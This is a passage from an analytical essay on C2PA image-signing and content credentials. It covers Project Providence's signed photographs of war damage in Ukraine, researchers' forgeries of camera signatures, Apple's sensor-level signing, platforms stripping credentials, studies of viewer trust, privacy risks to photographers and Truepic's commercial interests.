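Ibrahim had also told the senators to expect the International Organization for Standardization to approve C2PA's specification in 2025. C2PA's list of announcements up to July 2026 doesn't include an approval, but it has no entries for 2025, so the omission is only weak evidence that the approval didn't happen.

### Project Providence

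The US government was already paying for some work with signed pictures in Ukraine. Truepic (2023) announced Project Providence with Microsoft on 27 March 2023. Truepic's camera software signed the pictures, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service stored them.

The first users were documenters working with the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation. They photographed damage to cultural sites and infrastructure in Kyiv and its suburbs, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded their programme, and Pact, an international non-profit, ran it.

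Ibrahim said at the CSIS event that the partners wanted to use the technology somewhere urgent, and chose Ukraine because journalists couldn't reach some places and there was a lot of Russian disinformation. They settled on cultural heritage because buildings are "inanimate objects in known locations", which made the work less risky than photographing people. They asked the State Department's Office of Global Criminal Justice for advice and then approached USAID, which led them to Pact and the Anti-Corruption Headquarters. The Ukrainians were already risking their lives to photograph the damage for an interactive map, but they were using ordinary images.

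Ibrahim said "we" throughout, so it isn't clear who made these approaches. No source says that Ibrahim contacted the State Department, though a former diplomat would have been an obvious person to do so. At the event, Ibrahim presented the project in public and saw it as a response to the denials of Syrian footage that Ibrahim had encountered at the UN. Ibrahim also noted that Russia had voted in 2017 for a Security Council resolution condemning the destruction of cultural heritage.

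Photographing buildings made the project safer, but also an easier test than Syria. An investigator who doubts a picture of a ruined museum can often visit the museum, but governments had disputed images from Syria of things nobody can revisit, such as a dying patient or a cloud of gas. Signed pictures of buildings are still useful, because owners make repairs and later attacks add damage. Serhii Mytkalyk, who chairs the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, also wanted the record for reparations and rebuilding.

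By November 2023, according to Ibrahim, the group had documented the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites. He also relayed the group's report that Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least ten investigations using the images. A year later, Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery in conflict zones* reported over 500 attacks and mentioned support for prosecutors in "accountability cases". The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since one attack can damage several sites. But the second figure comes from Truepic's own case study, and neither source names a case or explains what the images contributed to it.

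After opening an investigation, prosecutors would still have to get the pictures admitted as evidence and prove things a signature can't show before they could convict anyone. For many war crimes, they would have to prove that the attack was deliberate. Public accounts of Project Providence don't mention a charge, a trial or a court ruling on any of its images.

Two officials at the CSIS event explained why courts might be slow to accept even signed pictures. Beth Van Schaack, the US ambassador-at-large for global criminal justice, said secure records of time, place and device would let lawyers move on to arguing about what an image shows. But she said many judges were unprepared for digital evidence, and some still dictated their judgments. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said scientists would have to show that such techniques were reliable before American courts would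 accept them.

Van Schaack also described a case that had gone further, even though its photographs had not been signed at capture. Taken during the Bosnian war in the 1990s, they had helped reopen a domestic investigation, partly because researchers could identify a man's side from his insignia.

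## Disputes over whether signed images can be trusted and will be used

Turek's condition, that scientists first show these techniques to be reliable, became harder to meet in 2026 because security researchers kept breaking them.

### Forged signatures

On 25 August, security researcher Buchanan published an AI-generated picture in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026). The picture had a valid credential identifying it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. Buchanan also posted a fake video on YouTube, which labelled it "captured with a camera".

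Buchanan didn't need to steal the secret signing key, which a security chip guards. The chip depends on the rest of the phone to give it genuine camera data, so somebody who has taken control of the phone can make it sign something else. Buchanan picked the Pixel because it was supposed to be the hardest target. Lynch and Hanna (2025) had announced that its camera app held the highest security rating C2PA defines, which was then possible only on Android. In the same post, Google (2025) cautioned that the credentials depend on an intact app and operating system with current security patches. Buchanan replies that patches sometimes come after the attacks are public and mostly can't fix hardware weaknesses.

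Buchanan says the companies concerned had at least 90 days' notice. Google apparently removed the YouTube label on the day of publication, but neither Google nor C2PA seems to have published a reply.

Buchanan expects governments and phone-forensics companies to stockpile such attacks privately. This is a problem for Ibrahim's case, because his original example was a government that lied about pictures. A government like Assad's could sign its own fake, or cite Buchanan's to cast doubt on genuine signed photographs. Buchanan demonstrated the forgery on Google's app, not Truepic's, but the argument applies to Android signing apps generally.

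In a second demonstration in October, described in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) photographed a lottery ticket, signed the picture, and edited in the winning numbers after the draw. The signature and a third-party time stamp from hours before the draw both stayed valid. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file outside the hash, partly because some file formats require it, so changing a pixel breaks the signature only if the hash covers that pixel. Buchanan thinks C2PA should list which parts of each format a signer may leave out and require checking software to enforce the list.

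Buchanan's work followed a broader study by academics, an independent researcher and a member of the US National Security Agency. That study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), concluded that C2PA was promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. In one of its examples, Adam Horshack had used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have exposed the forgery. Months later, an Adobe checking tool still showed the signature as valid, while another approved tool showed it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation, because C2PA makes checking for it optional.

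The same researchers found that some genuine credentials stop working. A signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Trusted time stamps are meant to prevent this, but the researchers could also replace them without detection. Such failures are a serious problem for war crimes evidence, which can be useful long after a war, as the Bosnian photographs that Van Schaack described were. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard in January 2026, but the researchers say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

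Apple (2026) announced a different design on 9 September, two weeks after Buchanan's first post. In the iPhone 18 Pro's optional Reference mode, the image sensor signs the raw data before the phone's software handles it. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. If the owner later wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signature, process the data as little as possible and sign the result. The owner can edit the ordinary photograph freely and still show the reference image beside it, like a film negative.

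In theory, this prevents the kind of attack Buchanan used on the Pixel, because controlling the phone's software no longer lets someone control what the sensor signs. Apple can also revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. Gregory calls the approach the most reliable yet seen for showing what was in front of a camera, but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Before the launch, Buchanan had predicted that attackers would turn to photographing screens if Apple secured the hardware well. Truepic has been testing for this since its early years.

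Apple's system is also new, and TechSpot described its resilience as untested in real-world use. It works only on phones that start at $1,199. At launch Apple didn't offer it in China, and users in the EU could view reference images but not take them. The fairest test would be to give outside researchers both kinds of phone and publish what each successful forgery cost and how quickly the maker revoked it. An insurer checking a dented door might tolerate forgeries that cost thousands of dollars each, but a war crimes court facing a hostile state probably couldn't tolerate them.

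### Getting credentials to viewers

Two years after Ibrahim warned the Senate about slow adoption and stripped credentials, Truepic conceded that labelling had fallen further behind.

In 2023, Truepic helped make "Mirror of Reflection", an openly labelled deepfake of Nina Schick. Truepic's 2025 blog post *From ‘Mirror of Reflection’ to AI slop* describes how Schick travelled to a rented studio in Amsterdam for hours of photography and voice recording, after which the team spent weeks training the AI model. Two years later, Truepic made a similar video in ten minutes, for free. The company had hoped that the first video would lead to widespread labelling, but it acknowledged that AI tools had spread faster than Content Credentials and that most AI platforms had not adopted responsible labelling and "may never do so".

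The admission weakens Ibrahim's case for labelling AI images but strengthens his case for signing real photographs. If most fakes will never carry a label, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing one, and signing real photographs becomes more valuable. The admission also partly serves Truepic's interest, because widespread unlabelled fakes give customers a reason to buy its product.

Labelling at the source doesn't help if the platform discards the label. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description. In 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still listed screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" among the things that remove credentials.

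There was some progress in July 2026, when C2PA announced that TikTok had moved up from general member to the steering committee. That gives TikTok a say in the standard, but Meta's example suggests that a seat doesn't guarantee that provenance will reach viewers. Meta joined the committee in September 2024, yet Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reported that as of April 2026 a picture on Instagram reached viewers with no verifiable provenance, even if the photographer had signed it in the camera. Fstoppers, a photography site, didn't describe a test, so this is weaker evidence than the Post's experiment.

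Google has gone further in its own apps. Since September 2026, Google Messages users on Android have been able to read a file's credentials by pressing and holding the picture, tapping "Info" and finding a section called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Google Photos has a section with the same name in its "About" panel. Most people probably won't look there unless they already doubt the picture.

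Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose phones sign a fifth of the photographs people post, half of those signatures survive uploading, and one viewer in twenty opens the menu. A viewer would then read a credential in only one of every 200 views. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by posting the same signed pictures to every large platform each month and recording what survives and what viewers see. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, already runs a similar monthly check on more than 500 news publishers, though it checks whether they keep photographers' credits, captions and rights information.

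### Whether viewers judge better

Even if every platform showed credentials, viewers would still have to understand them, which Ibrahim thought might be the harder problem. The University of Washington research he cited supports this worry more clearly than it supports the remedy.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues, including Adobe's Andy Parsons, ran an online experiment with 595 people in the United States and Britain. They measured how provenance information changed people's trust in images and videos on social media, and how accurate people thought these were. The information often made people doubt deceptive media, as Ibrahim wants it to, especially when it revealed that an image was a composite.

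But the researchers also showed people incomplete or invalid records, and in some of these cases people stopped believing genuine pictures. They confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. A record can be incomplete for ordinary reasons, such as a newspaper cropping the photograph in old software. If a Syrian photographer's pictures passed through several phones before reaching a newsroom, a warning about a broken record could discredit them, as the Syrian government wanted.

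A label that makes viewers more suspicious of all pictures can appear to improve their judgement, even if they are no better at telling real from fake. If it reduces belief in fake pictures from 60% to 40% and belief in real ones from 80% to 60%, viewers fall for fewer fakes but reject more real pictures, and the gap between the two is still 20 points. A useful experiment therefore has to include both real and fake pictures, and some of the real ones need damaged credentials or none.

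Young and colleagues described the same risk in Microsoft's 2026 report. An attacker could use an AI tool to change a trivial part of a real photograph of a political event, so that platforms label the whole image as AI-altered. They argued that showing the public nothing can be better than showing a result that may be wrong. That would reduce false alarms but leave many viewers with no information, since so many files lose their credentials before viewers see them.

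AI detection tools already mislabel some images. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found five images shared by politicians that Google's AI detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five images are too few to establish an error rate, but they show how an official-looking label can give someone a reason to dismiss a real picture.

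Ibrahim's answer is public education, which Feng and colleagues also recommended, along with clearer designs. It is not yet known whether education works. A platform could largely find out by teaching a random group of users what credentials mean, then comparing how well they and other users tell real pictures from fake ones over several months. The result would matter less for the people Ibrahim first had in mind, because a diplomat at the Security Council has staff who can read the full record, as does an insurer.

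### The safety of the person with the camera

WITNESS has wanted cameras to sign pictures for longer than Ibrahim has, but it worries more than he does that the resulting record could expose the person filming. The World Privacy Forum points out that cameras and editing software built on C2PA automatically generate many kinds of metadata.

In Ibrahim's view, photographers are protected by being free not to sign their images. Apple's opt-in mode fits this view, but Google's Pixel 10 signs every photograph taken with its camera app.

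Signing by default isn't necessarily worse for activists. If only cautious or political people switch signing on, a signature could mark them out, just as WITNESS feared a human rights app would. If every phone signs every photo, a signature doesn't single anyone out. But people may then stop believing unsigned pictures, which would leave a frightened witness little real choice about signing. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* leaves little room for Ibrahim's option not to sign.

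Better engineering can reduce this conflict. Google uses a different key for every picture, so nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to link photographs to each other or to their owner. Apple puts the same Apple signature on all finished reference images and, as Gregory notes with approval, doesn't need location data to verify them. These designs let people trust a picture without knowing who took it, which Gregory and others in the field had long asked for. But they can't hide what the picture shows, such as a recognisable view from a window.

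Some of C2PA's privacy measures have also weakened its security. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the Pixel 10 Pro keeps its location data outside the signed part of the file. The standard allows this so that people can remove a location later, but it also lets a forger insert a false one. When the researchers inserted a false location, a checking tool from ProofMode, the project that WITNESS helped to start, displayed it without any warning.

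C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional for a similar reason. Checking a single certificate with its issuer reveals that somebody is examining a picture signed with it. The researchers propose that software instead download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, which C2PA currently forbids. They also suggest extra signatures that would let people remove a location without letting anyone replace it. If those proposals work, privacy and security conflict less than C2PA's present rules imply.

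Outside researchers could test the promise of unlinkable pictures by trying to sort a large set of signed photographs by the phone that took them. It is harder to find out whether credentials have put anyone in danger. A documented arrest would be strong evidence of harm, but a lack of documented arrests would prove little, because secret police have no reason to explain how they found someone.

### How far commercial interest colours the case

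Ibrahim's byline in October 2026 named Truepic, and the article listed the company among those that sell image authentication. Readers could therefore see that Ibrahim's employer would benefit if AI systems had to use authenticated images, but not that one of the main sources was a business partner.

To show how bad insurance fraud had become, Ibrahim cited a survey by Verisk, which sells data and anti-fraud tools to insurers. Truepic had announced an integration with Verisk in September, a month before the article appeared. The article doesn't mention the integration. Disclosing it would have let readers know that both Verisk and Ibrahim had something to sell to insurers.

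The survey's figures don't show what share of claims is fraudulent, how much the fraud costs, or whether authenticated images reduce it. In the survey, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were fuelling a rise in digital media fraud, an opinion they could hold without having measured anything. The survey also found that 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, which would include an insurer that found a single doctored receipt among a million claims. Only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes, but the other 68% may include many who felt fairly confident, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

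Ibrahim also cited two government sources with no product to sell. South Korea had warned that AI was driving insurance fraud, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had asked the public for information about altered or artificially generated images in product recalls. The Korean warning supports Ibrahim's claim better, because the American agency hadn't yet reported finding a problem.

The 3,000% growth in deepfake phishing that Ibrahim cited in his 2024 Senate testimony is less well supported. It came from a HackerNoon article that doesn't appear to be the original source. The number matches one published in November 2023 by Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. Onfido reported a 31-fold rise in deepfake attempts over a year, which is an increase of 3,000%. If Onfido is the origin, as seems likely, the figure described people trying to fool identity checks with fake faces,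 not phishing, in which a criminal tricks a victim into handing over money or passwords.

Onfido's figure is also hard to interpret without a starting count, since a rise from 10 attempts to 310 would be a 3,000% increase. Ibrahim repeated a number many others were using at the time, and nothing suggests he meant to mislead. Still, it was a poor number to give Congress, and the error favoured his employer.

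Critics of the standard have interests too. Neal Krawetz, who co-wrote the April 2026 security study, has developed a rival way of signing files called SEAL. Anyone can still confirm the Nikon forgery by running the same image through the two checking tools. Ibrahim may still be right about insurance fraud despite Truepic's interest, but the evidence for that is harder for an outsider to check. An insurer could provide better evidence by requiring authenticated pictures for a random half of its claims and letting an independent auditor compare the two halves on payouts, fraud found, and the number of honest customers who gave up on the app.
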